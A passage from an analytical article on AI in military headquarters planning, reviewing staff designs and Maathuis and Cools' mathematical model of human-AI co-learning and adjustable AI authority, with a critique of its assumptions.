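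The designs are more useful as a guide to the risks of each arrangement. The Networked Staff keeps specialists who might know about a broken crane, but their reviews could slow the staff down. The Relational Staff gives the commander real alternatives but depends heavily on the commander's knowledge, and an enemy would have good reason to attack the few people able to do the job. The Adaptive Staff can respond quickly to news, but frequent changes could leave its officers unsure of the reasons for the current plan.

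Wilcox and Metcalf consider any such reorganisation premature. In War College experiments in 2025, language models could not reliably calculate, reason about geography or remember earlier work. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens this objection. Wilcox and Metcalf also worry about whether officers will understand the plan, and that concern doesn't depend on the quality of the model.

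### Changing the division during an operation

A staff might also give software more work when things are going well and take it back when they are not. In *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, Maathuis and Cools (2025) model this idea mathematically, with a person and an AI learning from each other as they work. Their model combines adjustable autonomy for the AI, several layers of human control, feedback in both directions, and joint decisions that come with reasons and confidence levels.

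The model tracks six quantities over time: the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared understanding of the situation (*S*), the person's trust in the AI (*T*), the AI's authority (*U*) and the person's workload. Authority changes at the rate

dU/dt = 0.45*T* + 0.35*S* − 0.25*σ*

where *σ* is the uncertainty of the environment. At the start of the simulation, *T* is 0.40, *S* is 0.25 and *σ* is 0.35, so the rate is 0.18 + 0.0875 − 0.0875 = 0.18. Shared understanding and uncertainty cancel out, and the AI gains authority because the person has some trust in it.

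Maathuis and Cools applied the model to an invented cyberattack that would shut down a coastal city's air defences for an hour but might also cut hospital data links. The person and the AI had to judge whether the expected harm to civilians was excessive compared with the military advantage. Both learned during the first 30 minutes, and trust improved. Then trust collapsed, the AI lost its authority and the military advantage also fell. The balance was favourable for only 44% of the planning period, which under the model meant delaying, replanning or abandoning the attack.

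No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values and the links between the quantities. They consider the model effective partly because the AI loses authority when uncertainty is high, but they designed it to do that. They also made military advantage depend partly on the AI's authority, so taking work away from the software automatically makes the attack look less worthwhile. In the workload equation as printed, the person's workload grows faster as the AI takes over more of the work, although the term for the AI's share is supposed to represent relief.

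Maathuis and Cools cite a 2025 study by van den Bosch and colleagues in which people and a robot carried out a search and rescue task. Structured exercises in learning together could improve people's understanding of the robot, but better understanding did not necessarily improve the team's performance. People would probably take longer to learn about an AI planner, because its mistakes are slower to appear.

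A headquarters can use the basic idea without the equations by deciding in advance when to take work back from the AI. For example, if two reports about a port contradict each other, officers could recalculate that part of the schedule by hand until someone resolves the contradiction. But such contradictions are most common in a crisis, when the staff is busiest. The headquarters would need enough officers who still knew how to build the schedule, and the smaller staffs that Jensen and Strohmeyer propose would have fewer of them.
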